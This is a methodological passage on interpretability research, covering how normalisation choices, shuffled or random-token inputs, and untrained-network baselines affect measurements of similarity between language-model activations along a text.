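Centring means subtracting the average activation. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) groups activations from a middle layer of Pythia 160M into clusters and compares the cluster centres. The average cosine between these centres is 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. Centring fails in the third case because the switching coordinate already averages zero. If its sign switched less often late in a text, similarity at a fixed lag would rise even after centring.

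Very long activations can also distort the average. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a few tokens, including the first of every sample, have activations 10 to 100 times longer than any others. Suppose a text has 100 unrelated activations of length 1 and one of length 100. Their average has a length of about 1 and points almost exactly along the long activation. Subtracting this average gives the 100 short activations a shared offset, which raises the expected cosine between any two of them from 0 to about 0.5. Researchers should therefore leave such tokens out of the average.

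Centring subtracts the sample average, so it removes real content that the whole sample shares. If the sample contains only contracts, for example, centring removes what the model represents about contracts in general. An improvement after centring can also be misleading. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses a correlation to score how faithfully a model represents demographic groups. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of groups, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested. The paper attributes the overall gain to better alignment of scale between types, and does not adopt centring.

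The order matters when researchers both centre vectors and scale them to length 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) takes the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token and compares their dot products with a fixed vector before and after scaling. The two sets of values were nearly uncorrelated without centring, but strongly correlated when the vectors were centred first.

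Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardising, cosines matched human judgements of word similarity more closely, and the apparent decline in quality in later layers disappeared. But standardising also makes a coordinate that hardly varies, and whose variation may be only noise, count as much as one that varies a lot. It also fails if the dominant direction varies between tokens and is spread over many coordinates, because no single coordinate stands out.

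The choice of tokens used to compute the mean and standard deviation also matters. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) standardises each coordinate over the tokens of a single response to remove baseline levels specific to that response. This would suit a study of changes within a response, but it would also remove the signal for a topic represented at a constant level throughout.

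Removing the directions along which activations vary most can deal with a dominant direction spread over many coordinates, but it may also remove a direction that represents the topic. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses this and other treatments as sensitivity checks on a measure of similarity between layers. In Gemma 3 12B, where the first token's activation is 11 times normal length at one layer, every treatment moved the result across a reference value, including scaling each token's activation to length 1 with no other change.

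Clipping replaces values beyond chosen limits with the limits. Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped activations before subtracting positional means. For each layer and sample, they set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values across all positions and coordinates. This limits the influence of a few huge coordinates but changes a tenth of all values, some of which may be strong responses to content. It also leaves an offset spread over many coordinates almost intact, as the second case in the table shows.

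They repeated the measurement without clipping in Gemma 2 9B, on two collections of text. The autocorrelations decayed at the same rate and the layers kept the same order, although their sum over all lags was slightly larger in the second half of the network. Clipping therefore did not create the pattern in that model. The check would have been more informative in Qwen3 8B, where a second very long activation sometimes occurs within a sample, often at a digit.

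Ranking replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same activation. A coordinate of 60 then counts only as the largest of 1,001, however far it is above the next. Timkey and van Schijndel mention rank correlation as an alternative that is robust to extreme coordinates. But ranking also discards whether a feature is barely or overwhelmingly the strongest, and like clipping, it leaves a spread-out offset mostly intact.

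All of these similarity measures discard some or all information about an activation's length, so researchers should report length as a separate curve. To test how much length matters for detecting concepts, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers that used activations scaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as those that used the original activations (81.1 compared with 81.6 per cent for truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B), while those that used only length were close to chance. Length still affected the models' output. When they strongly rotated activations towards a concept, also making the activations 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8.

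## Shuffled and random text as input

Two activations can be alike just because they come from the same token or because their texts share a vocabulary. To find out how much of a pattern comes from the tokens alone, researchers shuffle a text's tokens or replace them with random ones, run the model again and repeat the measurement. The conclusions they can draw depend on which properties of the text they kept. Altered text is also harder to predict than ordinary text, which can itself change the activations.

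### How often tokens coincide by chance

Take a language with only three tokens, which make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all text and come in random order. The probability that two positions hold the same token is the sum of the squared frequencies:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The probability that two positions hold the same token is 0.38 at every lag, although the text has no grammar or topic. If the three token embeddings are orthogonal, the cosine is 1 between embeddings of the same token and 0 between embeddings of different tokens, so the average cosine is also 0.38. This similarity can reach deeper layers through the residual stream.

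Cagnetta and Acevedo show that centring removes these chance coincidences. If each token is a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate, subtracting the average vector and taking the dot product of tokens x(t) and x(t − k) gives, on average,

P(x(t) = x(t − k)) − Σ p_i²

where p_i is the frequency of token i. The result is zero for independent tokens. If tokens five apart match 45 per cent of the time in the three-token language, it is 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07.

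For real embeddings the formula is only approximate, because related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have similar embeddings and also raise the average. This hardly mattered in Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language of 32 symbols, where the curves for bare tokens, random embeddings and trained embeddings nearly coincided from lag 2 on. However, natural vocabularies contain many more related tokens.

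The formula also assumes that token frequencies are the same at every position. Suppose the frequencies in the three-token language drift from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the start of each text to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 near the end. The chance of a coincidence then rises from 0.38 to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, although the tokens are still independent. Subtracting 0.38 everywhere would leave a false rise of 0.16. The correct amount to subtract is Σ p_i(t) p_i(t − k), which uses the frequencies at the two positions being compared.

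To match the token frequencies at each position without estimating them, researchers can take many texts of equal length and, separately for each position, randomly shuffle the tokens across the texts. This preserves the overall set of tokens at each position but breaks the relationships between tokens within each text. A rise in similarity that remains after the shuffle does not depend on what any one text is about.

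Frequencies also differ between texts. Suppose half the texts in the three-token language have frequencies of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other half 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, all in random order. The averages are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but two tokens from the same text match with probability 0.54 in the first half and 0.38 in the second, or 0.46 on average. The centred formula subtracts the 0.38 expected from the average frequencies, which leaves 0.08 at every lag. The curve never decays, which looks like long memory but only reflects the difference in token frequencies between texts.

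### What each altered input keeps

| Altered input | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | Length and positions | Token frequencies and everything else about the text |
| Tokens drawn by corpus frequency | Overall token frequencies, approximately | Each text's own vocabulary, all order |
| Tokens shuffled across documents | Overall token frequencies, exactly | Each text's own vocabulary, all order |
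| Tokens shuffled within a document | The document's vocabulary, including topic words | Grammar, phrases, the order of ideas |
| Shuffled blocks | Order inside each block | Order between blocks |
| Random word substitution | The place of every remaining word | The meaning of the replaced words |
| Long-range surrogate | Word frequencies, slow alternation between common and rare words | Grammar, phrases, meaning |

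In the first five rows, each input keeps at least as many properties of real text as the one before. Suppose similarity at a lag of 20 rises by 0.26 along real texts, as in the fictitious result of the first section. Suppose also that it rises by 0.20 after a shuffle within documents, by 0.14 after a shuffle across documents and by 0.12 for uniform random tokens. Nearly half of the rise then occurs for any of these inputs. The step from 0.14 to 0.20 comes from each document having its own vocabulary, and only the last 0.06 requires the original order. These steps are approximate shares of the effect, because cosines cannot exceed 1 and a cause can raise them less when they are already high.

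### Random tokens

To make uniform random text, researchers keep the start token and fill every later position with a token drawn from the vocabulary, with each token equally likely. They should exclude special tokens, which models may treat as the start of a new text.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) uses random text as a control in a study of models that combine attention layers covering only a window of recent tokens with layers that cover the whole text but have no position encoding. With natural text, the researchers had found a recency bias, meaning that the measurements favoured nearby tokens. They repeated the analysis on uniform random tokens, at the same positions and lags. The bias was present before training and grew with training and depth, so it does not require meaningful input. But because the trained models had learned from natural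 language, the control cannot show whether the bias would also have grown with other training data. The bias also carried over to the attention scores less consistently with random tokens than with natural text.

Sampling tokens uniformly produces very unusual text, because most vocabulary entries are rare in ordinary text. With 100,000 entries, two positions hold the same token with probability 1/100,000. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of ordinary text, two randomly chosen positions both hold "the" with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 250 times higher. A difference in activations between natural text and uniform random tokens may therefore reflect only how often common words repeat.

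Researchers can correct this by drawing each token with a probability equal to its share of a large corpus. Alternatively, they can join all the documents in the corpus, shuffle the tokens and cut the result into pieces of the original lengths, which keeps the counts exact. For a large corpus the two methods are practically equivalent. Neither preserves how token frequencies vary with position, so the swap between texts is better if that variation might matter.

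### Shuffling tokens within a document

The procedure has a few details that are easy to get wrong:

1. Split the text into tokens once and store the token numbers.
2. Leave the start token in place and shuffle the rest.
3. Feed the shuffled numbers directly to the model. Turning them back into text and splitting it again can produce different tokens and a different length.
4. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results for each text before averaging over texts.

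*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) shuffles text for Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the first token fixed and randomly reordering the rest. The tokens t₀, t₁, …, tₙ become t₀, t_π(1), …, t_π(n), where π is a random reordering of the numbers 1 to n. Moving t₀ would also move Llama's main attention sink, which could change the activations for a reason unrelated to word order. For the same reason, researchers should keep the first ordinary token fixed in a model without a special start token.

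Fernando and Guitchounts then analyse only the activation at the last position. The shuffle usually puts a different token there, so for a single text the comparison mixes the effect of token order with the effect of changing the last token. Averaging over many texts reduces this problem, and keeping the last token fixed removes it.

Shuffling a document keeps its token counts fixed, so two positions are slightly less likely to hold the same token than if each token were drawn independently at the same frequencies. In a text of ten tokens with counts of 5, 3 and 2, two different positions match with probability (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.31, compared with 0.38 for independent draws. For 1,000 tokens with the same proportions, the probability is 0.379, so the difference is negligible.

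Token shuffles differ from activation shuffles, such as the one Cagnetta and Acevedo use, which reorder activations after the model has computed them from normal text.

Shuffled text can retain more of the original order than intended. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined models that other researchers had trained on shuffled sentences. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using a model's activations for those words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 66 per cent of the time for a model trained on shuffled sentences, so that model had evidently learned something about order. The classifier was right 82 per cent of the time for a model trained on normal text and 50 per cent, or chance, for a model without position embeddings.

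One reason was that the words were shuffled before they were split into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Another was that short sentences often keep some of their neighbouring pairs by chance. In a random shuffle of n different tokens, any given pair of neighbours stays together in the same order with probability 1/n, which is 20 per cent for a sentence of five tokens but only 0.1 per cent for a text of 1,024. Shuffling sentence by sentence therefore preserves much more local order than shuffling whole documents.

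The number of shuffles needed depends on what has to average out. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether, after a repeated token, a model tends to predict tokens that appeared near that token's first occurrence. An association such as "blue" and "sky" could distort the result, so the researchers averaged over 5,000 random orders of a 501-token sequence. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses random orders for a similar purpose. Because every token is equally likely to occur at every position, a systematic difference between early and late positions cannot come from the particular tokens there. Repeated shuffles of one text average out the effects of any particular order, but they all share the same vocabulary, and only using more texts can average out its effects.

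### Shuffling blocks or only the beginning

Block shuffling divides the text into blocks of equal size and puts them in random order, keeping the order of the tokens within each block. The block size should suit the lag being studied. A text of 1,024 tokens has 1,004 pairs of tokens 20 apart. With blocks of 256 tokens, 94 per cent of these pairs lie inside a block and so stay intact. With blocks of 64, 70 per cent do. With blocks of 16, none do, and a pair stays intact only if its blocks happen to remain next to each other. At a lag of 20, large blocks therefore test whether distant context matters, while blocks of 16 also break up the pairs. Very large blocks need several shuffles, because one in 24 random orders of four blocks is the original text.

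*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares shuffling single tokens with shuffling blocks of four. The researchers shuffled the text before an answer, kept the answer fixed, and measured how much the covariance between the two sets of activations rose from a bottleneck layer to the final one. On their normalised scale, the rise with the original order was 0.228 larger than with single tokens shuffled (95 per cent confidence interval 0.111 to 0.322) and 0.120 larger than with blocks of four shuffled (0.051 to 0.173). Order within blocks of four tokens may therefore account for about half of the effect, but this estimate is rough because the two intervals overlap.

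*StructLens* (2026) shuffles single tokens and also short sequences of words, which keeps words whole. The paper links the tokens of a text into a tree by how similar their activations are, then counts branches made up of neighbouring tokens. The shuffled versions test whether such branches depend on natural word order or would also arise from position alone.

Researchers can also shuffle only the beginning of a text and measure the rest. *Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow* (2026) applies this to 1,945 Wikipedia passages in three small models. The researchers shuffled the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 95 per cent of each passage and compared every later token with the same token in the original. The measured tokens and their positions are therefore the same in both runs, which is not possible with a full shuffle.

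For each token after the shuffled beginning, the researchers recorded what proportion of the text up to that point was shuffled. If the first 40 of 100 tokens are shuffled, this proportion is 0.8 at position 50 and 0.4 at position 100, but position 50 is also much closer to the shuffled text. Even at a fixed position, shuffling more of the beginning brings the shuffled text nearer. Researchers could separate the effects of proportion and distance by comparing text where tokens 1 to 40 are shuffled with text where only tokens 21 to 40 are. The amount of shuffled text would then differ, but its distance from later tokens would not.

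### A surrogate with long-range correlations

In real texts, common and rare words are not evenly mixed, and the imbalance persists over hundreds or thousands of words. Shuffling the words destroys this property. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2026) describes a way to keep both this property and the exact word frequencies.

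To measure long-range correlation in a text, researchers first replace every word with its frequency rank, so that the most common word becomes 1. They subtract the mean from these numbers and form a running sum. They then divide the sum into windows of length L, remove a straight-line trend from each window and compute the typical size F(L) of what remains. If F(L) grows as L to the power α, then α = 0.5 indicates no correlation and higher values indicate persistence. Studies of real texts have found values between about 0.6 and 0.8, while shuffling the words brings α down to about 0.5. For a stationary series with persistent correlations, the correlation at lag k falls as k to the power −2(1 − α). With α = 0.75, the correlation falls only tenfold between lags of 10 and 1,000.

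To build the surrogate, the researchers generate random noise with long-range correlations, one value for each word in the text. They sort the values and assign the most common word to the lowest ones, the next most common word to the next lowest, and so on, using each word as often as the original text does. Then they put the values back in their original order and replace each with its word. Suppose a text contains "the" three times, "cat" twice and "sat" once, and the noise values are 0.4, −1.2, 0.9, −0.3, −0.8 and 1.5. The three lowest values become "the", the next two "cat" and the highest "sat", so the surrogate is "cat the cat the the sat". Turning noise into words weakens the correlation somewhat, so the researchers adjust the α of the noise, halving the search range each time, until the α of the surrogate matches that of the original text.

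The surrogates for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and the Latin text of Newton's *Principia* matched the originals' word frequencies and value of α. Researchers could use such text to test whether slow alternation between common and rare words is enough to make the similarity between activations decay slowly.

The surrogate would be a weak test of topic, however, because it groups words by frequency regardless of meaning, whereas neighbouring rare words in Darwin may all concern pigeons. The surrogate is also stationary, so it cannot reproduce word frequencies that drift along a text. Because it has no grammar, it is as strange an input for a language model as shuffled text.

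### More dimensions within a text, fewer across texts

The effect of shuffling can depend entirely on which activations a study compares. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi et al., 2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of all the activations in a text at one layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. Going from a point's second-nearest neighbour to its fourth-nearest doubles the number of neighbours, so the distance grows by a factor of about 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. The estimate is the d that best fits the ratios observed in the data. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the distances, and multiplying every activation by the same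 number doesn't change the ratios.

They took the first 1,024 tokens of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection. They then split each excerpt into blocks of 1,024/4^S tokens, where S runs from 0 to 5, and shuffled the order of the blocks. The block sizes are 1,024 (the original text), 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 (a full shuffle).

They compared 50 shuffled texts with the originals to measure how much each level of shuffling disrupted the text. BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share, fell from 1.00 for the original to 0.99 with blocks of 256 tokens, 0.86 with blocks of 16, 0.42 with blocks of 4 and 0.03 after the full shuffle. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, fell from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.76 at the same levels.

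The BLEU scores depend mostly on the block size. Counting how many sequences of up to four tokens remain inside a block gives predicted scores of about 0.99, 0.90 and 0.55 for blocks of 256, 16 and 4 tokens. A fully shuffled text still contains all the topic words, which helps explain its BERTScore of 0.76.

In Llama 3 8B, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers at every level of shuffling, and the peak rose as the blocks became smaller. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, the peak was higher for fully shuffled text than for the originals. Two other estimators gave the same ordering. Results for individual texts in Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B were similar, with each shuffled curve averaged over 20 random orders. The evidence that the peak rises with each level of shuffling is weaker than the evidence that it differs between original and fully shuffled text, because the researchers showed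 the intermediate levels for only one text, a scientific paper.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They shuffled the tokens of an entire collection, cut the result into sequences of 20 tokens and kept only the activation at the last position of each, so every set of points came from 10,000 different sequences. Normal text produced a clear peak in dimension in the middle layers across five models and three collections, while the dimension for shuffled text stayed low in all layers. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak depends on meaningful linguistic processing.

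The comparison is a little weaker because the paper used a version of the same estimator but chose the neighbours separately for normal and shuffled text. For example, for Llama 3 8B on a collection of novels, it compared the 32nd and 64th neighbours in normal text but the 128th and 256th in shuffled text. Estimates of dimension can depend on this choice. Halving or doubling the neighbour numbers changed the paper's results very little, but the difference here is fourfold.

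Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both effects with the same texts and model. They took 20 tokens from the middle of each of their 2,244 texts, shuffled the tokens within each sequence and measured the dimension of the last activations across texts. Shuffling lowered this dimension but raised the dimension within a single text. The contradiction therefore does not arise because one study shuffled across documents and the other within them.

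Their explanation is incomplete. They argue that tokens within a text share meaning, which keeps the dimension low, and that shuffling raises it by disrupting that shared meaning. Across texts, shuffled sequences have a lower dimension, which they attribute to the last tokens sharing less meaning. The explanation still lacks a reason why less shared meaning would raise the dimension within a text but lower it across texts.

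An invented example shows how shuffling can raise the dimension of activations within a text but lower it across texts. Suppose that in normal text, an activation varies in 30 directions with what the text as a whole is about, and in 10 more with the current token. The first 30 are constant within a text, so the dimension is 10 there and 40 across texts. Suppose also that the model cannot extract an overall meaning from shuffled text, so the 30 directions no longer vary, and that the activation varies with the current token in 15 directions instead of 10 because the tokens are less predictable. The dimension then rises from 10 to 15 within a text and falls from 40 to 15 across texts.

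This fits the suggestion in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) that models cannot combine the words of shuffled text into a meaning but still represent its superficial variety. The paper also shows that the result depends on the measure, since shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear dimension, the number of directions needed to contain all the points, in the same models. The two measures can diverge because a curve that winds through space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many directions it passes through. The dimension that Lubana and colleagues track along a text is a linear one computed across texts, so neither Cheng and colleagues' result nor Viswanathan and colleagues' predicts how shuffling would change it.

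Neither study measured how activations change along a text. Viswanathan and colleagues pooled all positions, and Cheng and colleagues used only the last position. For claims about temporal patterns, their results mainly show that "shuffling changes the geometry" is too vague to support a conclusion unless the researcher specifies the activations and the measure.

### Is the model reacting to surprise?

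Language models rarely see shuffled text in training, and they predict it badly. A difference in activations between normal and shuffled text may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty rather than the loss of the structure being studied. This also applies to studies of path straightening that use shuffled text as a control.

Viswanathan and colleagues computed each text's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Among unshuffled texts, those with higher surprisal also had a higher dimension, in all four models tested and from the early layers on. In OPT 6.7B the rank correlation reached 0.69 or 0.73, depending on which neighbours the estimator used. Shuffling raises surprisal, so this relationship alone would predict a higher dimension for shuffled text.

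They also suggest that the link arises because a model's final activations determine its probabilities for the next token, and activations that vary in more directions can support more varied predictions. In a simplified case where all possible probability distributions over D tokens are equally likely, the expected entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is about ln D − 0.42, so doubling D adds about 0.69. Real predictions are not spread so evenly, and the correlation between dimension and average entropy in Llama was 0.6.

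A further experiment addressed the objection that shuffled text is too strange by replacing between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in Wikipedia texts with random ones, leaving the other words in place. The dimension was already higher at 10 per cent, continued to rise, and typically levelled off at 40 to 60 per cent. This is good evidence that the model does not merely switch into a separate mode for gibberish. It does not rule out surprise as the cause, though, because each random word is surprising and more replacements mean more surprise.

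Viswanathan and colleagues say that the substitution keeps the syntax of each sentence intact. This is true only if each new word can play the same grammatical role as the old one. One of Cheng and colleagues' tests meets this condition by replacing a noun or verb with a random word of the same part of speech. Researchers could also choose replacements of similar frequency, so that rare words do not replace common ones. The resulting text is grammatical but makes little sense, so a pattern that still appears in it does not depend on what the sentences mean.

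Other inputs surprise the model less. Shuffling whole sentences keeps each one grammatical, and most of the surprise falls at the joins. Montemurro and Degli Esposti note that this kind of shuffle keeps word frequencies and local grammar but substantially lowers α, so it disrupts long-range structure. Shuffling large blocks also concentrates the surprise at the joins. With blocks of 64 tokens, leaving out the first ten tokens after each join discards only about 16 per cent of the data.

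Researchers can also measure surprisal directly and compare shuffled and ordinary texts with equal average surprisal. Fully shuffled text usually has no match because it is harder to predict than any ordinary text. Mildly block-shuffled text overlaps more in surprisal with difficult ordinary writing. If activations on these two kinds of text still show different temporal patterns when average surprisal is matched, it cannot fully explain the difference.

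### Topic and length cues that survive

A shuffled article about volcanoes still contains "lava", "ash" and "eruption", so a model can recognise the topic from the words alone. If activations remain similar across a long stretch of a shuffled document, the model may still be representing that topic. The result would then show that the similarity does not require word order, though it could still depend on content. Shuffling tokens across documents or drawing them by corpus frequency removes the topic cue. Comparing the results of these two controls with those from shuffling within documents shows how much the topic words contribute.

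Sentence length is a less obvious cue. Ravishankar and colleagues found that a model still learned some relation between positions when they trained it on text shuffled after tokenization. They suspected sentence length was the cause, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words. The relation disappeared when they kept the sentence lengths but replaced the tokens with random draws from the whole corpus. It returned when they drew tokens using different frequencies for short and long sentences.

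A similar cue could remain in a study of activations if short and long documents use different words, since only long documents reach late positions. Shuffling within each document would preserve this difference, but shuffling tokens across texts of equal length removes it.

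## Untrained models as a baseline

An untrained-model control uses the unshuffled text and the same network architecture, but replaces the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. Although this network has learned nothing about language, it can still produce strong temporal patterns, mainly because of how attention behaves before training.

### How averaging alone produces the rise

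In a network with small random weights, attention is close to a plain average. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a layer with H heads and activations of d entries, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It finds that the attention scores have a mean of zero and a variance of d²σ⁴/H. With the sizes of the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, H = 12, σ = 0.02), the variance is 0.0079, so a typical score is within about 0.09 of zero, and a typical attention weight at position t is within 10 per cent of 1/t.

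Suppose, then, that attention takes exact averages, and that the vectors it averages, v₁, v₂ and so on, are independent and random with length 1, and so nearly at right angles to one another. Let m(t) be the average of the first t vectors, and let s be an earlier position. The dot product of m(s) and m(t) is a sum over all pairs of vectors divided by st, and only the s pairs that match a vector with itself contribute:

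m(s) · m(t) ≈ s/(st) = 1/t

By the same reasoning, the squared lengths of m(s) and m(t) are about 1/s and 1/t. The cosine is therefore

cos(m(s), m(t)) ≈ (1/t) / √(1/s × 1/t) = √(s/t)

At a lag of 20, this gives √(20/40) = 0.71 at position 40 and √(380/400) = 0.97 at position 400. The fictitious researcher in the first section hoped to explain these same two values by a stable representation of the topic, but here they arise without any topic, grammar or learning. Subtracting the positional mean would not remove this rise.

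Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, checked part of this calculation. They fed sequences of 32 random vectors through a random attention block, and the size of the output fell almost exactly as 1/√t. They also derived what happens when averaging layers follow one another with nothing in between. After L such layers (three or more), the average cosine between the tokens of a T-token sequence is about

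1 − (1/L²)(1 − 1/T)

For 512 tokens, this is 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after 12.

### Each token's own vector can reverse the trend

A transformer adds the output of attention to the token's own vector, and this changes the result completely. Let each token's own vector have length 1. Let attention average vectors of length g that are random and at right angles to the tokens' own. The average then has a squared length of g²/t. The own vectors of different tokens add nothing to the dot product but make both activations longer:

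cos(x(s), x(t)) ≈ (g²/t) / √((1 + g²/s)(1 + g²/t))

The table shows the result at a lag of 20 for several values of g².

| g² | Position 40 | Position 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| 236 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| No own vector | 0.71 | 0.97 |

With g² = 1, similarity falls tenfold along the text. This is because the average shrinks as it includes more tokens, while the token's own vector keeps its length and makes up a growing share of the activation. Similarity rises along the text only when g exceeds about 30.

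Chi and colleagues' settings imply the value of 236 for the first attention layer. Their embeddings start out very small, and the layer scales them up before attention uses them. Similarity falls even though the vectors being averaged are about 15 times longer than the tokens' own embeddings.

Similarity in an untrained network can therefore rise or fall depending on the size of the weights, and at g² near 900 it is about equal at the two positions. Real networks also have many layers, and real texts repeat tokens, so a researcher who wants to know how the architecture affects similarity has to measure it by running the random network on the same texts.

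### A direction that unrelated texts share

The formula leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. Li and colleagues show that this part makes activations similar even across unrelated sequences. They fed 2,000 sequences of random vectors into a random 12-layer network and compared the last-position activations of different sequences. The average cosine similarity was 0.46 for the full network, 0.25 with only the feed-forward parts, and 0.0001 with only attention.

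The cause is the activation function in the feed-forward layers, which treats positive and negative values differently. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative value with zero, so its outputs have a positive mean. The weights that follow turn this mean into the same shift for every token. After one random ReLU layer, two unrelated vectors have an expected cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. With a symmetric function, the expected cosine stays at zero.

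Attention then amplifies the shared shift, as any averaging over tokens does. The cosine between averages of T tokens from two unrelated sequences becomes

(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T/(T + π − 1)

Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.98 for 128 tokens, as the formula predicts. The formula gives 0.95 for 40 tokens and 0.995 for 400. In this simplified setting without residual connections, similarity between unrelated texts rises with position. Comparisons between unrelated texts are therefore as necessary for the random network as for the trained one.

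### Similarity measured before training

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured autocorrelation in a small, five-layer GPT-2-style transformer before they trained it. The transformer read sequences of 32 symbols from an artificial grammar. The grammar starts from one hidden symbol and replaces each symbol with a pair, repeating this step five times in total.

The autocorrelation was positive and almost the same at every lag. It grew with depth, from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4, and was absent from the embeddings. These values are small but were far above the noise in a measurement that used more than 33 million sequences.

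The formula with the token's own vector accounts for the flat curve. When g²/s is small, the cosine is about g²/t and barely depends on the earlier position s. Cagnetta and Acevedo always compared earlier tokens with the same late one, so t was fixed. A value of 0.013 near position 32 corresponds to a g² of about 0.4, so the token's own vector dominates. At a fixed lag, similarity in such a network would fall as the text goes on, although the experiment did not test this.

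They too attribute the autocorrelation to averaging. Each layer adds another average, which would make the autocorrelation grow in proportion to the number of layers. Their calculation matches the sign, flatness and growth of the autocorrelation, but matches its level only to within a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 because it ignores variation in attention weights.

Training removed the flat component, so the trained curve is not just the untrained curve with something added. After 2,048 of about a million training steps, only about 0.001 of the flat component was left. By the end of training, the curve for layer 4 dropped sharply at lags that match the grammar's hidden units of four and eight symbols, by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

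All of these results come from one grammar and one training run. The sequences were only 32 tokens long, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a large model processing thousands of tokens of prose.

In other random transformers, tokens are far more similar to each other. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) developed a theory of the expected dot product between tokens of the same sequence in a random network. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) cites several reports that tokens become nearly identical after about 12 layers, a condition called rank collapse. Its remedies include scaling down what each layer adds, and dropout, which sets random entries to zero.

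*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) traces the collapse to uniform attention and shows that strong residual connections prevent it. Its predictions closely matched the average cosines in a random BERT model given children's stories, at several strengths of the residual connection. BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, so that result does not carry over directly to causal models. These theories describe the average over a whole sequence and do not cover lag or position. They do show that engineering choices unrelated to language can move the similarity in a random network from a few hundredths to nearly 1.

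### Ways to randomise a network

The simplest untrained baseline uses the model's weights from before its first training step. Some model releases, such as Pythia, include these weights. For other models, a researcher can draw new weights using the same initialization method. But training often changes the size of the weights a great deal, and this difference alone can reverse the trend in similarity.

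Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore also tested networks with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each weight matrix in a trained Pythia model. On several of their measures, these networks resembled the trained model more closely than networks with the original starting weights did. The researchers suspect this is because matching preserves the scale of the weights, which affects how activations grow through the layers.

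They also tested a version that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else. This matters for claims about topic because in a fully random network, "lava" and "eruption" start from unrelated vectors, so only exact repetitions of a token make two averages more alike. Trained embeddings of related words are already similar, so averaging them over a text about volcanoes gives a rough summary of its subject, even when the later layers are untrained. A rise in this version may therefore depend on content, but only on what individual words carry. If the trained model shows a larger rise, something in its layers contributes to it.

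*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to turn the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher makes B random networks, measures the same quantity in each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with a value at least as large as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

With one random network, the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. These networks need no training, so each requires only the computation to process the texts.

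Many studies use a single random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), for example, looks for individual coordinates of the residual stream that respond to recognisable groups of tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its random versions of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Mistral model scored 0.60 to 0.68, and the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84. The gap is convincing for Qwen and Gemma, where none of 175 candidate features passed the cutoff of 0.75 in the random network. In the random Mistral network 11 did, and with only one random draw per model, we can't tell whether another would have produced 2 or 30. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarity between embeddings that persists through the random layers.

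Untrained models can differ greatly from one random draw of the weights to another. Li and colleagues recorded the most likely next token for 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens in a random network with 1.2 billion parameters. With one draw, the same token was the most likely in 6.35 per cent of sequences, and with another draw, a different token was the most likely in 10.2 per cent. The direction that produces this bias is shared across texts and depends on the draw, so averaging over more texts does not remove it.

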